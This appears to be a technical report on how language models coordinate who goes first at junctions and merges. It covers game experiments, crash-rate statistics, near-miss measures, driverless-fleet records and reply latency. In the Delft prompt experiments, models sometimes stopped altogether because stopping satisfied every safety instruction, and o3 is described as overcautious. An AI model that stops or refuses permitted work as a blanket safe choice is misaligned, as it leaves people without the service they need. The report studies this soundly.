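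In the Chicken stories, both sides yielded in 77 percent of cases on average and exactly one side yielded in 13 percent. The remaining 10 percent were crashes or answers that didn't name an action. Cobben and colleagues count mutual yielding as a good result, which is right for their stories because the conflict ends when both parties back down. At an intersection, two cars that both stop still have to decide who goes first, so only the 13 percent of cases where exactly one side yielded would settle the conflict.

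In Battle of the Sexes, another of the six games, two parties need to agree on an option but prefer different ones. This is closer to a junction in one respect, because exactly one of them must give way. The models managed this in 47 percent of 141 stories, and the best of them, Claude 4.5 Opus, reached 68 percent. Two players with the same probability of insisting would reach 50 percent at most, so the average model did no better than two players who each toss a coin.

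These results come from models giving written advice to a party in a story. The models had no speeds or distances to judge and no second round, so the percentages don't estimate how often such models would crash cars. The results do show that a model can be cautious in nearly every case and still be poor at settling who goes first.

### Causes specific to language models

The Chicken stories give some evidence that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice. With Grok 4.1 Fast, both copies yielded in 40 percent of cases and exactly one yielded in 39 percent. If the copies had chosen independently and yielded just as often overall, exactly one would have yielded in 48 percent. Pairing different models made almost no difference in Chicken. It helped in Battle of the Sexes, by 6 percentage points on average and by 22 for GPT-5.2, because two different models insist at the same time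 less often.

Sinishaw and colleagues told 13 models that the other player was running the same model and asked them for the probability of each action. They scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst joint result, 0 is an equilibrium without coordination, and 1 is the best joint result. In games that reward different choices, several open-weight models scored below −0.5, while GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Luna could not have scored that high if both players had received identical requests, so it must have used some difference between them, most likely the roles of Player 1 and Player 2.

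Giving each agent a different role label may not be enough to prevent collisions, though. In one experiment in *Theory of Scene*, two agents had to collect eight balls, and a ball counted only if exactly one agent chose it. At temperature 0 they never finished, even when their prompts called one "Leader" and the other "Follower". After each collision, both changed their choice in the same way and collided again. In a larger test at temperature 0.7, agents that only reasoned about the scene succeeded in 41 percent of 150 episodes. Agents told to work out how to divide the targets and take their own role's share succeeded in 99 percent.

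**Each model predicts that the other will yield.** Going is the best response to a car that will stop, so the cars crash if both models predict this. Cobben and colleagues produced this effect by accident while testing remedies on six models. They told each side that the other intended to swerve, so going straight made sense for both. Crashes in the Chicken stories rose from 6 percent to 26 percent when the statement was a message and to 38 percent when it was a binding contract.

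Asking a model to predict its partner does not reliably help. In *Theory of Scene*, such predictions were right more than 90 percent of the time when both agents needed the same target, but only about 30 percent of the time when they needed different ones. A model facing a copy of itself can reason better by using their similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) sets out a theory in which a player's decision to change its strategy is evidence that a similar player will change too, and *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) applies a related idea to Chicken. With the numbers used here, two exact copies would choose the shared probability of going, p, that maximises −5p² − 2(1 − p). This is 0.2, half the equilibrium value. Both would then go in 4 percent of encounters instead of 16, so even perfect reasoning about a copy leaves some crashes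 if nothing distinguishes the cars.

A model with no record of earlier rounds can't tell that the two cars have been making the same choice. GPT-4 had no such record in either of its crashes. *LoopBench* (2025) gives its agents a history of their own and their neighbours' choices so that they can detect this repetition. A transcript in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) shows Claude Opus 4.5 using this kind of information in a game where two players must choose the same lever. It worked out that if each player copied the other's last move, they would swap forever. It concluded that exactly one should copy, and proposed a rule for which.

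Giving a model a history of past decisions can also do harm. *Do Language Models Mix?* asked six models to choose each of two options with equal probability and showed them their own earlier choices. Five of them switched options from one decision to the next 80 to 99 percent of the time. If two cars with this habit had both just stopped, both would very probably go next. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* describes a similar problem in simulated commuters with memory, who kept switching between two identical routes long after they should have settled.

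**Difficulty in randomising.** Choosing at random can break a tie, but models rarely do so when asked. *Do Language Models Mix?* also gave the models unequal probabilities to follow, such as one in ten. When they reasoned first, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the likelier option every time, and GPT-6 Luna did so in all but 6 of 960 replies. A car that always chose the likelier option would never go if told to go with probability 0.1, and would always go if told to go with probability 0.6. Its copy would do the same, so the two cars would wait forever at 0.1 and crash at once at 0.6.

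The models seem to have learned the theory. In many replies in a related game, they calculated the correct equilibrium but then picked a single action anyway. One reply included the words "But since I have to pick one". *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) found that stronger models randomise more when the prompt tells them that random play is the equilibrium, though not consistently. In *Failure to Mix* (2025), choices became erratic when the wording led models to guess at the opponent's thinking. Supplying an external random number largely solved the problem of following a stated probability. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, it reduced the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. However, some models that were left to choose their own strategy stopped using the random numbers when the stakes changed.

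**Mistaking a pause for giving way.** If both cars stop to be safe, each model may see a stationary car, conclude that the other is giving way, and go. Slow or outdated decisions make this worse, because a model may respond to a pause that has already ended. No driving experiment seems to have measured this effect in language models. The effect can't explain run 37 of the GPT-4 test, because the prompt didn't show that the other car had paused.

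The table lists what a tester can look for in each case.

| Cause | Sign in the log | Test that isolates it | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies reason alike | Both cars give nearly the same reasons and switch to "go" in the same round | Give one car a different model and leave the scene unchanged | Text games and target-picking games |
| Each expects the other to yield | Both sets of reasons predict a yield just before both cars go | State the other car's intention to neither car, to one, then to both | Text games |
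| No memory | The requests in successive waiting rounds contain no trace of earlier rounds | Add a record of past moves for neither car, for one, then for both | Text games; the GPT-4 driving test lacked a record but did not vary this |
| Difficulty in randomising | Repeated requests from one frozen moment nearly always return the same move | Supply random numbers with a stated probability of going, first one number for both cars, then a separate one for each | Text games |
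| Pause as invitation | "Go" follows the other car's stop more often than the positions alone would explain | Use a scripted car that stops, and show or hide its stop in the prompt | No direct evidence |

For language models driving both cars, the only direct evidence so far is the two crashes in the GPT-4 test, where the replies were too short to contain reasons. The crashes could have come from the copies reasoning alike, from their lack of memory or from chance. The frozen-moment test can begin to separate these explanations. The tester places both cars beside the conflict point and asks for each car's move a few hundred times. If car A goes with probability a and car B with probability b, and these probabilities stay the same while the cars wait, independent choices should produce a crash in a fraction ab/(a + b − ab) of full runs that start from this position. A clearly higher crash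 rate in those runs would mean that the two models' choices vary together from round to round, which chance alone would not explain.

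## How many runs a crash rate needs

The crash rate from a test is an estimate, because repeating the test would usually give a different count. In the GPT-4 test, Wang and colleagues recorded 2 crashes in 50 runs, or 4 percent. The true rate, meaning the share of crashes in an unlimited number of such runs, may be well above or below that. To compare two systems, or to claim that one is safe enough, we need to know how far off the 4 percent could be.

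### From a count to an interval

A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count. If every run has the same probability p of a crash and no run influences another, the probability of exactly k crashes in n runs is

P(k) = [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For 2 crashes in 50, the upper end of the interval is 13.7 percent, the value of p at which two or fewer crashes would occur in only 2.5 percent of tests. The lower end is 0.5 percent, the value at which two or more crashes would occur in only 2.5 percent of tests. Statisticians call this an exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval. Under the same two assumptions, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in at least 95 percent of tests.

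A common shortcut calculates the range as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured crash rate and n is the number of runs. It fails when crashes are this few. For 2 crashes in 50 runs, it gives −1.4 to 9.4 percent, which includes impossible negative rates and leaves out some higher rates that fit the data quite well.

| GPT-4 test | Crashes | Measured rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
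| Going costs 2 points | 2 of 50 | 4% | 0.5% to 13.7% |
| Going costs nothing | 3 of 50 | 6% | 1.3% to 16.5% |
| With white cars, each condition | 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| With white cars, all four conditions | 0 of 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.8% |

Wang and colleagues took the rise from 2 crashes to 3 as a sign of a trade-off between waiting time and safety. But with five crashes in all, one condition had to have more than the other, and even if the new reward had no effect, it would have had more crashes half of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise from 4 to 6 percent, a tester would need about 1,860 runs per condition. One extra crash can't establish the trade-off, though it may well exist, since cars that wait less in a game of Chicken do crash more.

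They also suggested a reason why no run with white cars ended in a crash: these cars leave the red and green ones less room to meet. But chance could plausibly explain it too. If the white cars made no difference, two crashes among 100 runs, half with them and half without, would both fall in the runs without them about a quarter of the time. Pooling all 200 runs with white cars reduces that to 4 percent, which is more suggestive of a real effect, but a tester should decide whether to pool before seeing the results.

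### The rule of three

A model can have a nonzero crash rate even if it never crashes in testing. If the true rate is p, the probability of n runs without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, so after n crash-free runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 50 runs, the limit is 6 percent. The table above has 7.1 percent because it uses a two-sided interval, which allows only 2.5 percent for error at each end.

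The same reasoning gives the number of runs a tester must plan for, and it extends to tests that allow a crash or two.

| To show a rate below | With no crashes | With one crash | With two crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 runs | 470 runs | 630 runs |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 runs | 4,700 runs | 6,300 runs |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 runs | 47,000 runs | 63,000 runs |

On the GPT-4 grid, a run from the edge takes at least eight steps, and each step takes two requests to the model, so 30,000 runs would need at least 480,000 requests.

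The tester has to choose the number of runs and the number of crashes allowed before starting. Suppose a tester plans 300 runs with no crashes allowed, but after seeing one crash extends the test to 470 runs and passes the system if it doesn't crash again. For a system with a true crash rate of 1 in 100, this raises the chance of passing from 5 percent to about 7.6 percent. A system also has to be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If the limit is 1 in 100, a system that crashes at half that rate gets through 300 runs without a crash only 22 percent of the time. A system with a crash rate of 1 in 1,000 does so 74 percent of the time.

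### Fifty runs that may count as fewer

All of these numbers depend on the runs being independent, which is doubtful with a language model. At the low temperature of the GPT-4 test, runs from the same starting cells tend to be alike, and in the extreme case 50 runs give little more information than one. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the starting cells varied, so the intervals above may be too narrow.

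Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem. If a tester repeats each starting scene m times, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs from the same scene, then n runs carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Take 3,000 runs, made up of 30 scenes with 100 repeats each, and a modest ρ of 0.1. They are worth about 275 independent runs. If none ends in a crash, the rule of three gives a limit of 1.1 percent instead of 0.1. Running 3,000 different scenes once each costs the same and avoids the loss. A crash-free test can't reveal ρ, because every outcome is the same, but the tester can get some idea of it from an outcome that does vary, such as which car goes first.

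The measured crash rate also depends on the choice of scenes. Suppose a model crashes in 4 percent of encounters where the cars start equally far from the centre and never crashes otherwise. On the GPT-4 grid, each car has four cells before the centre, so there are 16 pairs of starting cells, and the cars are equally far from the centre in four of them. A tester who uses only those four pairs will measure about 4 percent, and one who uses all 16 equally will measure about 1 percent. Both rates are correct, so a crash rate is hard to interpret without a list of starting positions.

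Reporting crashes separately for each starting time advantage, for example zero, half a second and two seconds, is better still. Someone who knows how often each occurs in real traffic can then weight the results to match. But each group needs its own 300 crash-free runs to show a rate below 1 in 100.

### Near misses

Because crashes are rare, traffic researchers often count close calls instead. Rahmani and colleagues define the two standard measures of close calls for cars on crossing paths.

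Time to collision (TTC) is the time left before the cars would hit each other if both kept their speed and course. For a crossing, Rahmani and colleagues calculate it from the car that goes second, as its distance to the conflict point divided by its speed:

TTC = d/v

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the gap that actually occurred. It runs from the moment the first car leaves the conflict point to the moment the second car arrives:

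PET = t(second car arrives) − t(first car leaves)

The two cars from the time-advantage example are both three seconds from the conflict point. Car A holds its speed of 10 metres per second. Car B brakes at 2 metres per second squared for three seconds and then holds its speed. Both distances are measured from the front bumper, and A is 5 metres long.

| Time | Car A | B's distance | B's speed | d/v for B |
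|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m away | 36 m | 12 m/s | 3.0 s |
| 1 s | 20 m away | 25 m | 10 m/s | 2.5 s |
| 2 s | 10 m away | 16 m | 8 m/s | 2.0 s |
| 3 s | Front reaches the point | 9 m | 6 m/s | 1.5 s |
| 3.5 s | Rear leaves the point | 6 m | 6 m/s | 1.0 s |
| 4.5 s | Gone | 0 m | 6 m/s | 0 s |

A leaves at 3.5 seconds and B arrives at 4.5, so the PET is 1.0 second. The lowest TTC depends on how strictly the tester applies the definition. After one second B has slowed enough that, at constant speeds, it would arrive just as A leaves. The cars are then no longer on course to collide, so a strict tester stops there and gets a lowest TTC of 2.5 seconds. A tester who keeps calculating d/v until A has cleared the point gets 1.0 second. Rahmani and colleagues say they continue the calculation until the second car passes. With this formula the minimum would then be almost zero for every crossing,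 but their averages are around 4 to 5 seconds, so they must have stopped earlier. Because two teams can publish quite different TTCs for the same driving, a tester should state the stopping rule.

A PET of 1.0 second is short for everyday driving. In the 1,185 crossing conflicts that Rahmani and colleagues examined, the PET between two human drivers averaged 4.1 seconds in Waymo's recordings and 4.7 in Lyft's. When an automated car crossed after a human driver, the PET averaged 5.3 seconds for Waymo and 7.4 for Lyft. They included only crossings with a PET under 10 seconds, so the averages depend partly on that limit.

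Near misses are most useful for comparing two versions of one system on the same scenes. If a change raises the share of crossings with a PET under one second from 20 to 30 percent, about 290 runs per version give an 80 percent chance of detecting it. A rise in crashes from 4 to 6 percent would need 1,860 runs per version for the same chance. However, the simulation must move cars in small enough steps to distinguish near misses from safe crossings. On the GPT-4 grid, a car that yields by one step enters the centre just as the other leaves, so safe crossings would routinely have the smallest gap the grid allows.

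Near-miss measures are less reliable as a forecast of crashes. Two cars that follow a clear priority rule can safely pass close behind each other, and two cautious cars may leave wide gaps at every crossing until both go at once. A car that stops for everything also gets an excellent PET, so a near-miss count needs a measure of delay beside it. Near-miss measures can also disagree with each other. PET favoured the automated cars when they crossed second, but human drivers who crossed after an automated car had to be ready to brake harder than drivers in other pairings.

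Rahmani and colleagues did not compare their measures with crash records. *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation*, a 2008 study for FHWA by Gettman, Pu and colleagues, compared simulated conflicts with crash records at 83 junctions with traffic lights. Junctions with more simulated conflicts tended to have more real crashes, and the number of conflicts accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in crashes. The exception was conflicts between crossing paths, which the simulation produced too rarely. A go-or-stop test depends on conflicts of this kind, so a low near-miss count in simulation is weak evidence of a low crash rate.

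### Human crash rates and the missing denominator

Traffic engineers usually express a junction's record as crashes per million entering vehicles. The *Highway Safety Manual* (2010), a standard American reference, has a formula for a rural four-way junction of two-lane roads with stop signs on the minor road only:

crashes per year = e^(−8.56) × (major-road traffic)^0.60 × (minor-road traffic)^0.61

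The formula takes traffic in vehicles per day and assumes a basic layout without turn lanes or lighting. With 5,000 vehicles a day on the major road and 1,000 on the minor road, it predicts 2.1 crashes a year. In that year 2.19 million vehicles enter the intersection, so the rate is about one crash per million entering vehicles.

GPT-4's two cars crashed once in 25 runs, but that rate shouldn't be divided by the human crash rate, because most vehicles that enter a junction meet no other car, whereas the test put two cars on crossing paths every time. A rough calculation of human crashes per encounter narrows the gap. Suppose traffic at this junction arrives at random and evenly through the day, and an encounter is any pair of cars from different roads due at the conflict point within two seconds of each other. There are then about 84,000 encounters a year. If every crash came from one of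 them, human drivers would crash once in 39,000 encounters. Counting only pairs due within half a second leaves 21,000 encounters and a rate of one in 9,800. The human benchmark therefore changes fourfold with the definition of an encounter.

The formula also includes rear-end and single-car crashes, which a simulation of two crossing cars can't produce, and it is based on reported crashes, while a simulator counts every contact. Drivers at this junction have a sign that settles priority and can brake after they start to move, while GPT-4's cars had no sign and couldn't brake once they were moving. A fair comparison would use the same kind of encounter for drivers and models. To show a rate below one in 39,000, a model would have to complete almost 120,000 independent runs without a crash.

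### What driverless fleets have recorded

Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, publishes its crash counts along with an estimate of how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The table gives its counts for crashes between vehicles at intersections, regardless of fault.

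| Intersection crashes between vehicles | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any reported injury | 15 | 404 | −96% |
| With an airbag deployed in any vehicle | 12 | 241 | −95% |

Chance can't explain a gap this large. Waymo's exact method for counts per mile, the counterpart of the exact interval for crashes per run, gives a range of 8.4 to 24.7 for a count of 15. The upper end is only 6 percent of the benchmark of 404. That benchmark depends more on judgement. Waymo weights human crash rates toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and it raises the injury figure because police never hear of an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that increase, the benchmark would be about 275, still far above 15. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, most recently one by Kusano and colleagues (2025) on 56.7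 million miles.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found a smaller advantage. It used the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and counted the crashes it judged serious enough that a reasonable person would have called the police. In about 50 million driverless miles through 2024, Waymo's cars had 23 such crashes in which one vehicle hit another from the side or at an angle, or 0.46 per million miles, compared with 1.18 for human drivers in the same areas. The ratio is 0.39, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.59. The human rate is based on 261,607 crashes, so nearly all the uncertainty in the ratio comes from Waymo's small count.

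The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Teoh and colleagues included crashes with only property damage and did not correct for crashes that human drivers leave unreported. Injury counts also favour a driverless fleet, however well it drives, because an empty car has no occupants to injure. Nobody was in the Waymo in 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes of all types that Teoh and colleagues analysed. They could not calculate a rate for Cruise, a competitor that has since closed, because it did not publish its miles in the same way.

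These per-mile rates combine junctions with and without traffic lights, and they include crashes that the automated car could do little to prevent. Across all companies, including cars with a safety driver, Teoh and colleagues found 45 side or angle crashes serious enough to report. They judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in six. When one model drives both cars in a simulation, it is responsible for every crash, so the simulated rate includes no crashes like the other 39.

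### Whether a language model decides in these cars

Waymo's driving system includes a model related to a chatbot. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two parallel networks. One combines data from the cameras, lidar and radar. The other is a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini and then adapted to driving, and it interprets rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both pass their results to a third component, the World Decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. A slide Waymo presented in 2026 has the same layout, with the decoder producing the driving actions.

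The decoder therefore produces the decision to cross, with the vision-language model as one of its inputs. How much that input matters when two cars reach a stop sign together is not public. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* contrasts this design with EMMA, an earlier Waymo research model that relied entirely on a vision-language model, and notes that such models may overlook or hallucinate objects. After the decoder, a separate onboard system monitors every path the driving software proposes (Waymo, 2026). The Gemini assistant that passengers talk to has no part in these decisions. It can pass on a request to pull over, but *Waymo's self-driving cars get Gemini integration* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that it cannot control the car's movement or route.

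Waymo's crash record also spans several generations of software. Its driverless miles go back to 2020, and roughly 100 million of the 271.3 million were driven in the first half of 2026. Waymo does not break down its crash counts by software version, so they can't show whether adding a vision-language model made crossings safer. They also provide no crash rate for a language model that decides on its own whether to go or stop.

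## Testing with realistic motion and against human drivers

On the GPT-4 grid, cars stopped instantly but could not brake once they had started to move. Two studies from Delft University of Technology had language models drive cars that speed up and slow down gradually, and compared their driving with that of people in the same simulated task. Mooi (2026) developed the prompt for a January master's thesis, *Are base Large Language Models good human driver models?* Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) published a fuller comparison in April, *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*.

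### Two cars, one lane

In this task, two roads of equal priority merge in a Y rather than cross, and a car approaches on each. Neither driver can see the other until the cars come out of tunnels. The drivers can change speed but cannot steer. Each of the 11 starting conditions combines a difference in speed with a projected headway, which is the distance by which one car would lead at the merge point if both held their speed. In all 11, the cars collide if neither driver changes speed.

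One language model drives both cars. Once a second, in a separate request for each car, the program sends the model that car's speed, the other car's speed and distance, the distance to the merge point, a record of the past two seconds and the car's previous plan. The model replies with a letter for merging first or yielding, two or three sentences of explanation, and 20 numbers that set the car's acceleration for the next four seconds. The simulator carries out the first second of this plan before the next request. Neither car can accelerate or brake at more than 2.5 metres per second squared. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, two reasoning models from 2025 that both companies have since replaced, each drove 110 runs, ten per starting condition.

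At a merge, as at a crossing, one car has to go first and the other has to give way. A car that yields too late at a crossing hits the other from the side, but after a merge both cars travel in one lane at similar speeds, so a car that yields late may still drop in behind. A tester therefore can't apply crash rates from the merge to a crossing, but the effects of model, prompt and timing should carry over. Each run also ended when the first car reached the end of the track, so a run in which the second car stopped and never moved again would have counted as a success.

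The prompt describes each car as being on one of two branches, without mentioning left or right. When the cars start level and at the same speed, both requests therefore contain the same information, and copies of a model tend to choose alike in that situation. Gradual motion can break this symmetry in a way that the grid did not allow. At the temperature of 1.0 that Mohammad and colleagues used, two replies to the same request can differ slightly, which puts one car ahead. The next pair of requests includes that small lead, and both models can use it to settle who goes first.

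### Crash rates for two models and for people

| Driver of both cars | Crashes | Crash rate | 95% exact interval | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in a simulator | 28 of 990 | 2.83% | 1.9% to 4.1% | 3.85 m |
| o3 | 0 of 110 | 0% | 0% to 3.3% | 9.28 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 of 110 | 25.45% | 17.6% to 34.6% | 3.84 m |

The gap is the distance between the cars when the first reaches the merge point. Mohammad and colleagues report the human crash rate and the number of runs without a crash (962), which together imply 28 crashes in 990 runs.

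Gemini crashed far more often than either o3 or the human drivers, and chance can't explain the difference. Whether o3 is safer than people is much less clear. If its true crash rate were 2.83 percent, there would be about a 4 percent chance of seeing no crashes in 110 runs. The evidence is weaker still if the ten repeats of each starting condition are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the 110 runs would provide only as much information as about 58 independent ones, and the upper end of the range for o3's crash rate would rise to 6.2 percent.

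Gemini had a record of the past two seconds and could explain its choice and brake at any time. GPT-4 had none of these on the grid. Gemini still crashed in a quarter of its runs. Memory and reasoning may help, but they don't guarantee that two copies of a model will coordinate on which car goes first.

The human figures also need careful interpretation, because the participants watched the cars from above on a screen and could not get hurt. Mooi points out that drivers on real roads accept gaps of about 10 metres at comparable speeds, so the people in the simulator probably took unusual risks. o3 looks overcautious compared with them, but its gaps are close to those on real roads. The 2.83 percent crash rate does not represent ordinary driving either, since the rough estimate for a rural junction with stop signs was one crash in tens of thousands of encounters.

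### Why the average gap hides the crashes

Gemini crashed nine times as often as the human drivers, yet its mean gap was within a centimetre of theirs. One reason the means are so close is that Mohammad and colleagues calculated them only from runs without a crash, which excludes 28 of Gemini's 110 runs. If each crash counts as a gap of zero, the mean falls to 2.86 metres for Gemini and 3.74 metres for the human drivers.

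Even in runs without a crash, Gemini left gaps in different places. The table uses the regression lines that Mohammad and colleagues fitted to the gaps, for cars that start at the same speed.

| Projected headway | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 3.5 m | 2.7 m | 8.1 m |
| One car 4 m ahead | 4.2 m | 4.3 m | 10.0 m |

Gemini left about as much room as people did when one car had a clear lead, but less when the cars were due to arrive at the same time, which is when room matters most. Testers who use gaps as a safety measure should therefore report the smallest gaps for each starting condition and count each crash as a gap of zero.

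The models also used speed differently from people. For a given projected headway, the faster car starts further back. People tended to let the slower car, which was in front, merge first. With Gemini the faster car tended to go first, and with o3 relative speed had no clear effect. If a Gemini car came up faster from behind a human driver, the person might expect to go first because they were ahead, and Gemini might also try to go first because it was faster. No one has tested that pairing in this task, and testing Gemini only against a copy of itself cannot reveal the problem because both copies share the same tendency.

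The drawback of o3's wide gaps was that both cars departed noticeably from their starting speed in 94.5 percent of its runs, compared with 53 percent for people. Often, only one car needed to slow down. The analysis excludes one o3 run that did not finish, but that alone doesn't show that the cars were waiting for each other.

### A prompt that is safe with only one model

Mooi built the prompt with a third model, GPT-4.1, by adding one element at a time to a bare description of the road, positions and speeds. The bare version crashed in 70 percent of runs. Asking the model to first decide whether to yield and then plan its acceleration cut the crash rate to 39.1 percent, the lowest for any single addition. Adding driving rules, including "Always avoid collisions", coincided with a rise to 86.4 percent.

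Adding a target speed to the prompt had the worst result, with crashes in 99.1 percent of runs. The cars held their speed until they hit each other, departing from their starting speed by only 0.02 metres per second on average. Mooi kept the line anyway, because without it the car would stop, which satisfied every safety instruction. With GPT-4.1, one line of text could switch the car between the two basic errors, crashing and stopping early.

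The final prompt combined the target speed with the elements that had helped GPT-4.1. With this prompt, o3 had no crashes and Gemini had 28. Mohammad and colleagues then removed one line of the prompt at a time, a method called ablation.

| Removed from the prompt | o3 crash rate | Gemini 2.5 Pro crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 25.45% |
| Record of the past two seconds | 2.73% | 38.18% |
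| The car's previous plan | 2.73% | 16.36% |
| Instruction to avoid collisions | 3.64% | 30.91% |
| Instruction to drive like a human | 1.82% | 14.55% |
| Instruction to keep a distance and avoid risk | 0.91% | 26.36% |
| Instruction to keep reassessing | 0.91% | 27.27% |
| Decision to merge or yield before planning | 0.91% | 38.18% |

Mohammad and colleagues report 55 runs for each ablation, but this can't be right for all of them. A crash rate of 0.91 percent would mean half a crash in 55 runs, but one crash in 110. All of o3's rates and Gemini's 26.36 percent correspond to whole numbers of crashes in 110 runs. Several of Gemini's other rates fit either number of runs. The number of runs changes the width of the confidence interval, which for a rate of 38.18 percent is 25 to 52 percent with 55 runs and 29 to 48 percent with 110.

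The ablations make o3's perfect score look less impressive. Assuming 110 runs for each version of the prompt, o3 crashed 15 times in the 770 runs with a line missing. If the missing lines made no difference, there would still be about a 13 percent chance that none of those 15 crashes fell in the 110 runs with the full prompt. Across all 880 runs, o3 crashed 1.7 percent of the time, which may be a better estimate of its crash rate than zero.

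The evidence that any single line of the prompt affects crashes is weak. Removing the instruction to drive like a human reduced Gemini's crashes from 28 to 16, but this result is borderline, and one borderline result among seven ablations is unsurprising. The evidence for a difference between the models is much stronger, since Gemini crashed four times as often with its best prompt as o3 did with its worst.

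Several lines of the prompt also seemed to affect different models in opposite ways. When the prompt left out the model's previous plan, Gemini crashed less and o3 slightly more. The same happened when it left out the instruction to drive like a human. Mohammad and colleagues conclude that each part of a prompt biases a model in its own way and that these biases don't transfer between models.

The prompt's wording helps explain why. It tells the car to leave "an appropriate distance" and take no risks "unless the situation demands it", but it sets no minimum gap and doesn't define such a situation, so each model has to fill these in from its training. o3 left about 9 metres and Gemini less than 4. A prompt with explicit numbers might reduce the difference, but the Delft studies did not test one. Until someone shows that a prompt transfers between models, a tester should repeat the whole crash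 test whenever the model changes, even if the prompt stays the same.

### Stopping distance, query rate and reply time

A car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the Delft limit, takes 20 metres to stop. It also keeps moving until the model has received new information and replied. Let T be the longest wait until the next observation, τ the time the model takes to reply, and b the braking rate. Then

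distance needed = v(T + τ) + v²/2b

With one query a second and an instant reply, a car can travel 10 metres before the next query and then needs 20 metres to brake, so it may need 30 metres to stop. Suppose one car is 25 metres from the conflict point and has just been queried when the other, which had been slowing down, speeds up again. The first car covers 10 metres before its next query, which leaves 15. Even braking at its limit, it reaches the conflict point at 5 metres per second. If it could brake at 5 metres per second squared, it would stop with 5 metres to spare. The Delft cars had no such emergency braking, so a real car might have avoided some of Gemini's crashes.

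However, the models had unlimited time to respond, because the simulation did not have to run in real time. Mooi considers o3 too slow to control a moving car. Newer systems vary widely in response time. *FlashDrive* (2026) measured 717 milliseconds per reply for Alpamayo 1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's driving model, and reduced this to 151 milliseconds, largely by avoiding repeated computation. The earlier driving VLAs that *AutoMoT* (2026) compares with its own model took between 430 milliseconds and more than 10 seconds.

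General-purpose models are slower than most of these. In *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026), four such models drove a real Toyota Corolla around a course of cones in a parking lot, with a person ready to brake. The car could keep moving while the model computed its next command. The median time from a model's previous action to its next motion command was 4.9 seconds for GPT-6 Astra, 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 12.5 for Grok 4.6 and 22.2 for Claude Fable 5.1.

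The table shows how far a vehicle would travel in these times at 10 metres per second. The last column adds 20 metres for braking but leaves out the distance travelled while waiting for the next observation.

| System | Reply time | Distance during the reply | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMoT | 0.12 s | 1 m | 21 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with FlashDrive | 0.15 s | 2 m | 22 m |
| SimLingo | 0.43 s | 4 m | 24 m |
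| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.72 s | 7 m | 27 m |
| AutoVLA, fast mode | 1.07 s | 11 m | 31 m |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4.9 s | 49 m | 69 m |
| OpenEMMA | 7.7 s | 77 m | 97 m |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | 10.5 s | 105 m | 125 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 22.2 s | 222 m | 242 m |

The researchers used different hardware, and the *DrivingBench* times include the agent software around each model, so small differences in reply time are weak evidence that one model is faster than another. A single reply time can also mislead. AutoMoT can produce a new action every 37 milliseconds if it updates its reasoning less often. If the decision to yield comes from the reasoning, the slower reasoning rate limits how quickly the car can respond at a junction, so a tester should ask for both the action rate and the reasoning rate.

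Reply time also changes what counts as an early stop. For AutoMoT, stopping 60 metres from the conflict point is very early, but a car that depends on GPT-6 Astra at this speed would have to start deciding more than 60 metres away.

Slow replies cause needless waiting as well as late braking. In *DrivingBench*, Claude Fable 5.1 never sent a new command while an old one was still running, so the car repeatedly stood still while the model generated its next command. GPT-6 Astra, the only model to finish the course, sometimes overlapped its commands. Although it never requested more than 1.5 metres per second, its car typically travelled about 4 metres between each image and the command based on it. *RT-VLA* (2026) gives only one example, a simulated parking exit in which SimLingo was still trying to merge into traffic after a faster model had finished its route.

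*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) isolates the effect of old information in a larger test. It uses layered control, pairing a slow language model with a small, fast network that controls the car. When the fast network used the newest camera image at every step instead of every other step, route completion rose from 82.1 to 94.0 and red-light violations fell by a third. Running a red light is a failure to stop in time, so this result is more relevant to the junction problem than most tests of delay.

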